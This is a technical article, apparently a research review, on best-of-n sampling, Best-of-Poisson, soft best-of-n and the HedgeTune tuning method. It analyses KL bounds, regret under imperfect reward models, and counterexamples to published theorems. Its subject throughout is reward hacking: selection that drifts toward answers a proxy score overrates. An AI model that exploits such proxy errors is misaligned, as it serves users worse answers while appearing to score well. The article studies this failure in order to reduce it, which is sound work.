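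*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) explains this by showing that best-of-n is essentially what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would produce after a particular increasing transformation of the reward. RLHF trains a model toward the tilted distribution. In terms of the quantile u, best-of-n has density n·u^(n−1), which is proportional to exp((n − 1) log u), so it is exactly the tilted distribution for the reward log u with inverse temperature n − 1. Near the top of the range, where most returned answers lie, log u is close to u − 1. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the tilted distribution, so best-of-n is also close to the tilted distribution for the reward u.

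For raw rewards, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the optimal solution as answers get longer, in a model whose symbols are independent. The number of draws has to grow exponentially with the length, so the theorem has little bearing on pools of five or ten answers.

### What the random pool size adds and costs

The practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any positive value. In slides for the paper, Khalaf and colleagues say that best-of-n gives only coarse control over the KL divergence, whereas a random n gives continuous control. The steps are largest for small pools. Going from one draw to two raises the mean quantile from 0.50 to 0.67 and the divergence from 0 to 0.19 nats. Best-of-n has no setting between these, but Best-of-Poisson with μ = 0.5 gives a mean quantile of 0.57. At n = 50, one more draw changes the divergence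 by only 0.02 nats, so few users would need a finer setting.

The best-of-n density is also defined for fractional n, but Beirami and colleagues note that it may not be clear how to sample from it. A much simpler randomization also gives continuous control. Using four draws for 66% of prompts and five for the other 34% gives the same mean quantile of 0.811. The divergence is then about 0.690 nats, slightly lower than the fractional formula gives at n ≈ 4.3, and the pool size never varies by more than one.

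Beirami and colleagues also analyse rewind-and-repeat, another selection rule that can be compared at this mean. It keeps sampling until an answer's score reaches a fixed threshold. If a fraction w of the model's answers would reach the threshold, the mean quantile is 1 − w/2, the divergence is log(1/w), and the average number of draws is 1/w.

| Rule, set to a mean quantile of 0.811 | KL (nats) | Average draws |
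|---|---|---|
| Rewind-and-repeat, accepting the top 38% | 0.975 | 2.7 |
| Best-of-4 or best-of-5, at random | 0.690 | 4.3 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 4 | 0.6739 | 5.0 |
| Poisson count with zeros redrawn, β ≈ 5.14 | 0.6733 | 5.2 |

In this comparison, every reduction in KL divergence requires more draws. The largest reduction comes from replacing the threshold rule. Switching from the mixture of best-of-4 and best-of-5 to Best-of-Poisson lowers the divergence by only about 0.016 nats and takes 15% more samples. The threshold rule would also need a different score cutoff for each prompt to keep accepting the top 38%, which requires knowing that prompt's score distribution.

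Best-of-Poisson needs more samples on average than best-of-n to reach the same mean quantile, because extra draws have diminishing returns. A pool of size N has a mean quantile of N/(N + 1), which rises more slowly as N grows, so larger-than-average pools raise the overall mean by less than smaller ones lower it. The difference is always less than one draw, and at most about 19%. With an average of five draws, the mean quantile is 0.833 for best-of-5 and 0.811 for Best-of-Poisson, though best-of-5 is also further from the reference model, at 0.81 nats compared with 0.67.

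The pool size also varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of √μ. At μ = 4, about one prompt in 55 gets a single answer, and so no selection, while about one in 20 gets nine or more. The algorithm sets the count before generation starts, so the answers can still run in parallel. But unlike with best-of-n, a service has to provide for the larger pools, and two users who send the same prompt may get very different amounts of selection.

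### Quantiles, raw scores and true reward

These figures all treat the proxy quantile as the reward. Khalaf and colleagues write that assuming uniform rewards loses little generality, because any scores can be converted to quantiles. This is correct for describing what Best-of-Poisson returns, since the rule uses only the order of the scores. But the rule may not be close to optimal for the original scores, because tilting by those scores also depends on the gaps between them.

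In the three-answer model from the previous section, best-of-5 has an average reward of 0.28 at a divergence of about 0.60 nats, while the tilted distribution has 0.37 at the same divergence. Best-of-Poisson reaches this divergence at μ ≈ 4.5 with an average reward of 0.29, so it closes only about a tenth of the gap between best-of-5 and the tilted distribution. Like best-of-5, it moves much of the probability to the middle answer.

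The paper also presents Best-of-Poisson as a way to approximate RLHF at inference time, so a developer can try different strengths without training a new model for each. The approximation holds if the RLHF reward is the quantile. Training on raw reward-model scores leads toward a different tilted distribution, which Best-of-Poisson may match poorly.

The near-optimality also applies only to proxy reward, so a rule with the best trade-off between divergence and proxy reward can still favour answers that the proxy overrates. At the same mean quantile of 0.811, Best-of-Poisson takes 4.9% of its answers from the top 1% of proxy scores, compared with 4.2% for best-of-n and 5.0% for the tilt. If the proxy's worst errors are concentrated in that top 1%, the rules closer to the optimum return more of them.

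## What the proofs guarantee when the score is wrong

Some guarantees for these selection rules hold however bad the score is, because they only limit how much a rule can raise the probability of an answer that the reference model rarely gives. Others assume that the score's errors are small on average. Both kinds are simplest to state for rewards between 0 and 1, so this section assumes that range until it discusses unbounded scores.

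### A cap on how likely any answer can become

Each of these rules can only return an answer it has drawn, so it can raise any answer's probability by at most a factor equal to its average number of draws. This cap is n for best-of-n and μ + 1 for Best-of-Poisson. Both rules' densities reach these caps at the top of the score range.

Soft best-of-n has a tighter cap that also depends on β. By Lemma 1, pₙ(y)/π_ref(y) is the average of n divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(β(r(Yᵢ) − r(y))) over the other n − 1 draws. With rewards between 0 and 1, each term in that sum is at least e^(−β), so

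pₙ(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β)).

This is at most the smaller of n and e^β. At n = 1,000 and β = 3 it is about 20, compared with 1,000 for best-of-1,000, and more draws can't raise it above e³, or about 20.1.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a hidden flaw, and the proxy gives these flawed answers the top score. Best-of-1,000 returns a flawed answer whenever it draws one, which happens 63% of the time. The soft rule, with a cap of 20, returns one at most 2% of the time. But best-of-20 has the same cap and returns a flawed answer about 2% of the time, using 20 samples instead of 1,000.

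Caps are mainly useful against rare failures. If 5% of the reference model's answers have a flaw, a cap of 20 still allows a flawed answer every time.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a rule that caps how much any option's probability can rise. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, which raises no option's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. If the score omits some harm, measured so that it is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the reference distribution, or ten times at q = 0.1. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

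Taylor also proved that this is the best possible rule for someone who knows only a limit on the reference distribution's expected cost. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the option whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor, so the worst-case expected cost depends only on that factor. If the factor is capped at 1/q, multiplying the probabilities of the top-scoring fraction q by 1/q and giving everything else zero probability yields the highest expected score.

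Rewind-and-repeat, the threshold rule from the previous section, is a quantilizer if its threshold always admits the same fraction of answers. At a mean proxy quantile of 0.811, its cap of 2.7 is the lowest of the rules compared there, and the tilted distribution's cap of 5.2 is the highest. Their order by KL divergence is the reverse. A rule that is nearly optimal by one measure can do poorly by the other because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the boost over the returned answers, while the cap is the largest boost any answer can get.

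A cap also limits how wrong the score of the returned answer is on average. Let MSE be the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward under the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under a selection rule π is at most the square root of MSE times the average of π/π_ref over the answers π returns. That average is no larger than the cap, so

average error of the returned answer ≤ √(cap × MSE).

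If the flawed answers above each have an error of 0.9 and all other scores are exact, the MSE is 0.00081. The limit is then 0.13 with a cap of 20 and 0.90 with a cap of 1,000.

### The bounds for soft best-of-n

Aminian and colleagues studied soft best-of-n with an imperfect proxy in the 2025 version of their paper. Their first result is the logarithm of the cap. The KL divergence is an average of log[pₙ(y)/π_ref(y)], so it can't exceed the largest value of that logarithm:

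KL(pₙ‖π_ref) ≤ log[n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))].

At n = 1,000 and β = 3, the bound is 2.98 nats, but the actual divergence is about 0.31 nats if the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As β goes to infinity, the bound becomes log n, which is nearly 1 nat above the standard best-of-n formula. That formula is also an upper bound on the true divergence, so the true divergence must be at least nearly 1 nat below log n. An appendix to the paper is therefore wrong to report that the gap between the bound and the true divergence vanishes in this limit.

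To measure the proxy's error, the paper uses a tilted average of its square:

ε_β = (1/β) · log E[exp(β(r* − r)²)],

where r* is the true reward, r is the proxy reward and the average is over the reference model's answers. As β approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary MSE, and as β goes to infinity it becomes the largest squared error of any answer. In the example with one flawed answer in 1,000, ε_β is 0.0008 at β = 0, 0.0034 at β = 3, 0.15 at β = 10 and 0.81 in the limit. A sharper choice thus comes with a stricter error measure, in which rare but large errors eventually count for everything.

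The next result concerns the improvement in true reward over the reference model. Write B for the cap and A for 1 + n·e^(2β)/(n − 1)². The theorem is

improvement ≤ √(½ log B) + min{1, √(½ · B · β · √ε_β · A)}.

The first term, which comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to the KL bound, limits how much soft best-of-n could gain if it used the true reward. The second limits how much the expected true reward can change when selection uses the proxy instead of the true reward. Both terms grow with β when the pool is large. Aminian and colleagues treat the first as a benefit to increase and the second as damage to reduce, and infer that some intermediate β gives the best balance for a given n.

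The theorem doesn't support that inference, because it gives an upper bound on the improvement and adds the two terms together. A worse reward model therefore raises the bound. To guarantee an improvement, a theorem would have to subtract the possible damage from a gain that the rule is certain to make. The bound is also too high to be informative in many cases. At n = 1,000 and β = 3, the first term alone is 1.22, but a reward between 0 and 1 can't improve by more than 1.

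Their regret bound is more useful because it is a ceiling on a loss. Regret here means how far the expected true reward falls short of what a rule would get by always returning a truly best answer. Let C_true be 1 divided by the reference model's probability of giving an answer with the highest true reward, and define C_proxy in the same way for the highest proxy reward. If the best answers make up 1% of the reference model's output, C_true is 100. The bound is

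regret ≤ √ε_β · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2 log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + log(C_true)/β.

- The first term is the effect of reward error. It is larger when the top answers are rare, because a small average error can then hide a large error on exactly those answers.
- The second is the cost of a limited pool. It follows from the earlier bound on the distance between soft best-of-n and the tilted distribution, and it disappears as n grows.
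- The third is the cost of softness, since a soft choice sometimes passes over the best answer. It falls as β rises.

Raising β therefore increases the first term and reduces the third, and an intermediate β can minimize their sum. Best-of-n has an infinite β, so the third term vanishes, but the first contains the largest error of any answer.

### A smaller bound does not mean a smaller loss

The bound can be compared with the actual loss in an invented example. The reference model gives three kinds of answer:

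| Kind | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Best | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With an unlimited pool, soft best-of-n equals the tilted distribution, the second term of the bound is zero, and the other quantities follow directly:

| β | Published bound | Sharper bound | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.85 | 0.39 |
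| 11 | 18.7 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 14 | 23.8 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 28.6 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| ∞ (best-of-n) | 37.5 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

An intermediate β of about 14 is best here. But the published bound is smallest near β = 2.8, where the rule barely improves on the reference model. The bound is six times larger at β = 14 than at β = 3, even though the actual regret is lower at β = 14. Every value in the bound column is also above 1, the largest possible regret.

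The sharper bound comes from keeping the ordinary MSE at a step of the proof where Aminian and colleagues replace it with ε_β, which is never smaller. The tilted distribution maximizes proxy reward minus KL/β, so its average proxy reward is at most log(C_true)/β below that of the truly best answers. Switching from proxy reward to true reward changes the average by at most √(C_true × MSE) for the best answers and √(C_β × MSE) for the tilted distribution, where C_β is the average of π_β/π_ref over the answers the tilted distribution returns. Adding these three terms gives the sharper bound for an unlimited pool.

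This version still has an intermediate minimum, at a β of about 11, close to the true optimum in this example. A larger β now hurts because C_β rises as the rule concentrates on rarer answers, not because of the tilted error measure.

The paper's formal comparison of the two rules has further problems. Its Remark 5.6 gives a condition under which the bound for soft best-of-n is smaller than the bound for best-of-n. The condition uses the difference ε_∞ − ε_β, but the bounds contain the square roots of these errors. The correct condition is

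log(C_true) ≤ β · (√ε_∞ − √ε_β) · (√C_proxy + √C_true).

When the two square roots add up to more than 1, the published condition can hold even though the soft rule has the larger bound. By the paper's definition of ε_β, the quantity β(ε_∞ − ε_β) never decreases as β grows. Its limit is minus the logarithm of the probability of the largest error, and this limit is 6.9 in the example. This contradicts the remark's other claim, that the quantity returns to zero as β goes to infinity and so must peak at some finite β.

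Even a correct condition would only compare upper bounds on regret, and the rule with the smaller upper bound can still have the larger regret. Whether softness helps on real prompts has to be tested by experiment, as Aminian and colleagues did with a weak reward model. Comparing the rules with an unlimited pool also doesn't settle whether softness is needed. In the example above, best-of-170 has a regret of 0.19, which is lower than soft best-of-n achieves at any β with an unlimited pool.

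### Best-of-n with very large pools

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a different bound for ordinary best-of-n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

regret ≤ C/n + √(n × MSE).

C measures how well the reference model covers good answers, and equals C_true if the comparison is with the truly best answers. The first term falls as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term is the error limit from the cap, and for best-of-n the cap is n.

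They also proved that the second term can't be improved in general, because for each large n there is a problem on which best-of-n loses that much, up to logarithmic factors. To see why, suppose one overrated answer has probability 1/n and error δ, and every other score is exact. Then MSE is δ²/n, so √(n × MSE) is δ, and best-of-n draws the overrated answer about 63% of the time.

Aminian and colleagues point out that their bound for best-of-n, unlike this one, stays finite as n grows. The two results don't conflict, because theirs holds C_proxy fixed as n grows, while in the case just described the top-scoring answer gets rarer as n grows, so C_proxy equals n.

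Choosing n well balances the two terms, but the resulting guarantee is only of order MSE^(1/3). The best possible guarantee for any method is of order √(C × MSE). With an MSE of 0.0001 and all constants set to 1, the two guarantees are 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-n reaches the better rate, up to a logarithmic factor, under the stronger assumption that no answer is much rarer under the reference model than under the policy used for comparison.

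Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which replaces the KL penalty with a χ² divergence penalty. This penalty grows with the average of π/π_ref, so it penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than KL does. Above a cutoff, the method's weights rise linearly with the proxy reward instead of exponentially. With a well-chosen penalty, it achieves the best possible rate, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. They also note that in some cases the tilted distribution, which soft best-of-n approximates, doesn't achieve that rate at any β.

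The difference was smaller in practice. Huang and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers per GSM8K question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. According to Huang and colleagues, the methods probably performed similarly because every answer in these tasks was either right or wrong. In that case the stronger assumption adds nothing to the weaker one, and a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal.

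Expected reward is also only one measure of success. In the talk *When Best-of-N is Worse*, Block, a co-author of the paper, argues that best-of-n can be optimal for expected reward and still lead to severe reward hacking or have a poor win rate.

### How the errors are distributed

A single average such as MSE doesn't show how errors are distributed among the highest scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out the true reward of best-of-n's chosen answer as the pool grows without limit, assuming that true reward is bounded and each score adds an independent error to it. With normally distributed errors, the true reward approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off between the reference model's average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to that average.

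Even normally distributed errors can cause more harm than that if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Best-of-n then picks the answers with the noisiest scores, and its true reward can fall below that of a random choice. Gui and colleagues also checked 65 combinations of tasks and trained reward models. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

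Uneven errors are a case where an intermediate β can be derived directly, without comparing bounds. Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. These are the same gaps as in the earlier example with a crossover at about 23 draws. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of exp(βr) is exp(βm + β²s²/2). With an unlimited pool, soft best-of-n therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

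exp(β − 0.48β²).

This factor peaks at 1.68 when β is about 1.04 and falls back to 1 at β ≈ 2.08. Beyond that, the rule favours wrong answers. At β = 1, soft best-of-n keeps nearly all of its advantage however large the pool gets, but best-of-n returns a wrong answer almost every time once the pool is large enough.

That protection depends on the average of exp(βr) being finite. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x goes to infinity as x grows. For such scores, the average of exp(βr) is infinite at every positive β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and soft best-of-n has no limit to converge to. The cap of e^β no longer applies either, because it required rewards between 0 and 1, so the only cap left is n, the same as for best-of-n.

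One extreme score can dominate the exponential weights in soft best-of-n. Suppose the probability that a score exceeds s is 1/s² for s above 1. Among 1,000 draws, the median highest score is about 38 and the median second-highest is about 24. At β = 1, this gap makes the top answer roughly 800,000 times as likely to be chosen as the runner-up, so soft best-of-n behaves like best-of-n. With standard normal scores and the same β, the top answer of 1,000 would be chosen only about 1.5% of the time.

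*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that, with heavy tails, the proxy reward can rise sharply with no gain in true reward, even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small. In the same example, scores above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 adds about 20 to the average proxy reward but gives a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats.

Reward models may not behave this way. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found a reward only about 1.9 above average. Returning that text 1% of the time would add 0.02 to the average reward and 13 nats to the KL divergence. But the search covered only a small part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores don't rule out the uneven errors described above.

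*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy tail" in another sense, for bounded scores when many answers lie close to the maximum. Extreme scores can't dominate the exponential weights in that setting because the scores are bounded.

Converting scores to proxy quantiles before the soft choice prevents extreme scores from dominating, since quantiles lie between 0 and 1. With β = 3 and an unlimited pool, the soft choice can then raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 3.2. But the conversion preserves the order of the answers, so any answers that got the highest scores through errors still have the highest quantiles.

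## HedgeTune and the assumption of a single peak

The bounds in the previous section explain why an intermediate setting can be best, but they can't locate it, because the location depends on how true reward varies with the proxy score. HedgeTune measures that relationship. Khalaf and colleagues designed it to find the hacking threshold, the value of n, β or μ beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. (Their formal definition picks the largest setting that beats everything above it. Every setting past the peak of a falling curve has that property, so they presumably mean the smallest.)

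### How the procedure works

HedgeTune runs once on a calibration set before deployment. It uses only the scores, so it works with language models and reward models whose internals are hidden.

1. The reference model generates M answers, and the developer records a proxy reward and a true reward for each. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true rewards from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model too expensive to run on every request.

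2. HedgeTune ranks the answers by proxy reward and replaces each score with its proxy quantile u. This gives a curve r\*(u), the average true reward of answers at quantile u.

3. A selection rule with setting θ returns quantile u with some density p_θ(u), so its expected true reward is f(θ) = ∫ r\*(u) p_θ(u) du. The derivative is

   f′(θ) = average of r\*(u) · ψ(u, θ) under p_θ, where ψ(u, θ) = ∂ log p_θ(u)/∂θ.

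   Here ψ is the relative rate at which the density at u grows as the setting rises.

4. A standard root-finding method looks for the θ at which this derivative is zero. Bisection, for example, starts from two settings where the derivative has opposite signs and keeps halving the interval between them. For best-of-n, HedgeTune rounds the root to a whole number.

When there are several prompts, the answers to each prompt need their own ranking. A mediocre answer to an easy prompt may score higher than the best answer to a hard one, so a combined ranking would not describe a choice among answers to the same prompt.

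### The condition for each rule

Best-of-n has density n·u^(n−1), so ψ = 1/n + log u. The threshold satisfies

∫₀¹ r\*(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor ψ is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 4 the dividing point is 0.78, so a slightly larger n shifts probability from answers below the 78th percentile to those above it. The threshold is the n at which the true reward gained above the dividing point equals the true reward lost below it. For the earlier invented curve u − u¹⁶, the derivative of expected true reward with respect to n is 1/(n + 1)² − 16/(n + 16)², which is zero at n = 4, the best setting in that table.

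Best-of-Poisson has density (1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u)), and its threshold satisfies

average of r\*(u) · [u − 1 + u/(μu + 1)] = 0,

with the average taken over the quantiles that the rule returns.

Soft best-of-n is harder because its density has no simple formula. For this rule n is fixed and β is the setting to tune. In their appendix, Khalaf and colleagues start from a single pool with quantiles U₁, …, Uₙ and selection probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ. Raising β changes Pᵢ at the rate Pᵢ(Uᵢ − Ū), where Ū is the average quantile under those probabilities. Multiplying by the true rewards and adding up gives the covariance, within that pool, between the true reward and the quantile of the chosen answer V. Averaging over pools gives the condition

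E[Cov(r\*(V), V | U₁, …, Uₙ)] = 0.

The main text of the June 2025 version gives a different condition, that the plain covariance of r\*(V) and V over all returned answers is zero. The plain covariance is the average within-pool covariance plus a second part that arises because some pools happen to contain higher quantiles than others. Changing β can't change what is in a pool. With n = 1, β has no effect and the within-pool covariance is always zero, but the plain covariance usually isn't. The two covariances agree only in the limit of infinite n, when every pool looks alike.

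The plain covariance can produce a false threshold. Suppose the reference model gives three equally likely answers with proxy rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0.2, and soft best-of-2 chooses between two draws. Expected true reward always rises with β, from 0.40 at β = 0 to 0.44 as β goes to infinity. But the plain covariance falls from +0.033 to −0.043, crossing zero at β ≈ 1.4. A developer relying on it would stop at that β, where the expected true reward is only 0.42.

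In a separate error, the pseudocode in the same version applies the soft probabilities twice, first to draw an answer from the pool and then to weight that answer's contribution. If every answer had the same true reward, changing the setting would make no difference and the derivative should be zero, but this calculation gives a positive number for any β above zero. The appendix describes a correct alternative that simulates many pools, computes the covariance within each one and averages the results.

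### A test case with a known answer

Khalaf and colleagues check the procedure on a toy problem in which the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its highest value is 1. This curve is close to zero for most answers, peaks at u = 12/13, or about 0.92, and falls back to zero at the very top score. With C = (12/13)¹²/13 as the scaling constant, best-of-n has expected true reward

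n / [C(n + 12)(n + 13)].

| n | Mean proxy quantile | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

If we treat n as continuous, the derivative is zero at n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 give exactly the same reward. The peak is fairly flat. Using 8 or 20 draws instead of 12 loses only about 5% of the true reward, so a rough estimate of the threshold is good enough here.

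Best-of-Poisson reaches its highest true reward, 0.667, at μ ≈ 12.4. The tilted distribution peaks at 0.666, and best-of-12 reaches 0.679. The differences are tiny, but this ranking is the reverse of the methods' ranking by proxy reward at a given KL divergence.

Khalaf and colleagues report that HedgeTune recovers the true threshold for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson in this problem. For soft best-of-n, they write that the usual estimates of the density cause numerical instability. To plot results for that rule, they tried 600 values of β between 0.0001 and 10,000 and used 120,000 samples to estimate the true reward. With a pool of 80 and a suitable β, soft best-of-n gets about 0.67, compared with 0.32 for best-of-80. With very small pools, no β reaches the peak, because the pool rarely contains answers from the quantiles where true reward is highest.

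### The claim that there is only one peak

Finding a root is enough only if there is one root to find. Khalaf and colleagues support this with a theorem that they call the inevitability of reward hacking. It makes three assumptions:

- Raising the setting shifts probability steadily toward higher quantiles. Formally, if θ₂ > θ₁, the ratio p_θ₂(u)/p_θ₁(u) increases with u.
- The function ψ(u, θ) is continuous and increasing in u.
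- The true reward is bounded and never negative.

Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson satisfy the first two conditions. The conclusion is that expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Even if correct, it would not make hacking inevitable, because it allows true reward to improve steadily. A simpler argument shows when hacking must occur under best-of-n. As n grows, the returned quantile approaches 1, so for a continuous curve the expected true reward approaches r\*(1), the true reward at the top of the proxy ranking. If the expected true reward exceeds r\*(1) at some finite n, it must eventually fall as n increases.

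A corollary sorts the possible outcomes into four regimes according to the slope of the true-reward curve at its two ends:

| Regime | Slope at u = 0 | Slope at u = 1 | Claimed effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive | True reward keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | positive | negative | It rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | negative | positive | It falls, then rises |
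| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative | It keeps falling |

The paper's own toy problem doesn't fit the table. Its curve, u¹²(1 − u), has slope 0 at u = 0 and a negative slope at u = 1, which the table classes as immediate decline. But true reward more than triples, from 0.19 to 0.68, before it falls.

The error is using the slope at u = 0 to predict the effect of weak selection. With one draw, the returned answer is equally likely to come from any quantile, so the effect of weak selection depends on the whole curve. The difference in true reward between best-of-2 and a single draw is ∫ r\*(u)(2u − 1) du, which is twice the covariance between true reward and proxy quantile under the reference model. A second draw therefore helps exactly when that covariance is positive, as it is in the toy problem. The sign of the covariance also determines whether a small increase from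 μ = 0 or β = 0 helps, provided soft best-of-n has at least two answers to choose from.

The slope at u = 1 is a better guide. When n is large, nearly all returned answers come from just below the top, so a negative slope there means true reward is falling.

### A true reward that turns twice

The theorem is false. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers with proxy quantiles from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.9 to 0.99, and 0 for all others. A reward model might produce this pattern if it gave low scores to short correct answers, high scores to some detailed correct ones, and its highest scores to elaborate mistakes. Best-of-n returns an answer from the lower group with probability 0.5ⁿ and from the upper group with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. The expected true reward is the sum of these two probabilities.

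| n | From the lower group | From the upper group | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

As the number of draws increases, true reward falls, rises and falls again. A few extra draws make the good answers in the lower half unlikely to be picked, but it takes many more to pick from the upper group reliably. With still more draws, the picked answer usually comes from the overrated top 1%.

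This reward is bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires. It jumps between 0 and 1, but the theorem doesn't assume continuity, and smoothing the jumps slightly would barely change the numbers. The problem also occurs with Best-of-Poisson, which gives 0.59, 0.41, 0.70 and 0.36 at μ = 0, 3, 25 and 100. Soft best-of-n with a very large pool follows the same pattern, because the tilted distribution does.

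In this example, the derivative for best-of-n is zero at n ≈ 3.4 and n ≈ 24.7. Starting from n = 3, Newton's method converges to the first root, the low point between the two good settings, and rounding gives best-of-3. Bisection between 1 and 100 can't start because the derivative is negative at both ends. A developer who trusted the theorem would conclude that selection only does harm and would use a single draw, missing the higher peak at 25.

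HedgeTune can choose a bad setting even when the curve has only one turning point. In the regime that Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking, that turning point is a minimum, so the root is the worst setting available. A root is a peak only if the derivative changes from positive to negative there, and the published pseudocode doesn't check this.

### The gap in the proof and a way to close it

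The proof relies on a result by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. If a fixed function h(u) changes sign once, from negative to positive, and the densities p_θ satisfy the theorem's first assumption, then the average of h under p_θ changes sign at most once as θ rises, also from negative to positive.

Khalaf and colleagues apply this to h(u) = r\*(u) · ψ(u, θ), whose average is the derivative f′(θ). For any fixed θ, h changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, but h also depends on θ. Under best-of-n, its sign changes at u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.37 at n = 1 and 0.99 at n = 100. Karlin's result does not apply here because it requires h to stay fixed as θ changes.

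If the argument were valid, it would also prove that reward hacking can't happen, which clearly contradicts the paper. Karlin's result preserves the order of the signs, so f′ could only go from negative to positive. True reward could then never rise and later fall, so the toy problem would be impossible.

A stronger assumption about the true reward restores the conclusion. Suppose r\*(u) rises up to some quantile c and falls after it. Integrating by parts, the derivative for best-of-n is

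f′(n) = ∫₀¹ r\*′(u) · uⁿ · log(1/u) du,

where r\*′ is the slope of the true-reward curve. This slope doesn't depend on n, which is what the original proof lacked. Dividing by cⁿ leaves the sign of f′ unchanged and replaces uⁿ with (u/c)ⁿ. Below c, the slope is positive and (u/c)ⁿ shrinks as n grows. Above c, the slope is negative and (u/c)ⁿ grows. The integral can therefore only decrease, so it crosses zero at most once, from positive to negative, and any root is the peak.

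The same argument works for Best-of-Poisson, where

f′(μ) = ∫₀¹ r\*′(u) · u(1 − u) · exp(−μ(1 − u)) du,

and the multiplier is exp(μ(1 − c)). A version of it also covers the tilted distribution. If the true reward instead falls and then rises with u, reversing the signs shows that there is at most one turning point and that it is a minimum.

Both u − u¹⁶ and the toy curve satisfy the new condition. So does the earlier model in which correct and wrong answers have normally distributed scores and wrong answers have the larger variance. In that model, the chance that an answer is correct rises with its score and then falls. Training does not guarantee that a reward model satisfies the condition, so whether it does is an empirical question.

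Khalaf and colleagues still made the single-turning-point claim in their slides for NeurIPS later in 2025. They applied it to any "greedy" method, meaning one that becomes more likely to choose a response with a higher proxy reward as its setting rises. They presented the claim as the idea behind HedgeTune, which searches for the maximum on the assumption that there is at most one.

The paper's appendix acknowledges that the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to soft best-of-n with a fixed pool, even though this rule seems to fit that informal description, since a higher β favours the higher-scoring answers in every pool. The same passage describes the theorem as guaranteeing at least one threshold, whereas the theorem states that there is at most one. Using a root finder for this rule is also difficult because, as β grows, the choice within each pool becomes certain and the within-pool covariance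 shrinks toward zero, whether or not true reward has peaked. A derivative close to zero at a large β may therefore mean only that β no longer has any effect.

### Searching the whole curve

The calibration set already contains enough information to avoid the single-peak assumption. Sort the M answers to a prompt by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. If someone picks n of them at random without replacement, the answer in position i is the top-scoring one with probability

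C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities estimates the expected true reward of best-of-n, without bias, for every n up to M. The developer can then pick the highest value on the whole curve. For Best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-n, a grid of settings serves the same purpose.

This needs the same labels as HedgeTune and adds very little computation, since most of the computation goes into generating and scoring the answers. It would find the peak at 25 in the counterexample, given enough answers. When a developer has preference data but no true reward model, Khalaf and colleagues recommend ordinary hyperparameter search, which means trying a range of settings and comparing the results.

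Both approaches need true rewards, and the labels that matter most are scarce. In the toy problem at n = 12, only 8% of the calibration answers lie above the dividing point, e^(−1/12) ≈ 0.92, yet best-of-12 returns an answer above it 63% of the time. With 100 labelled answers to a prompt, about eight would determine one side of the balance that sets the threshold.

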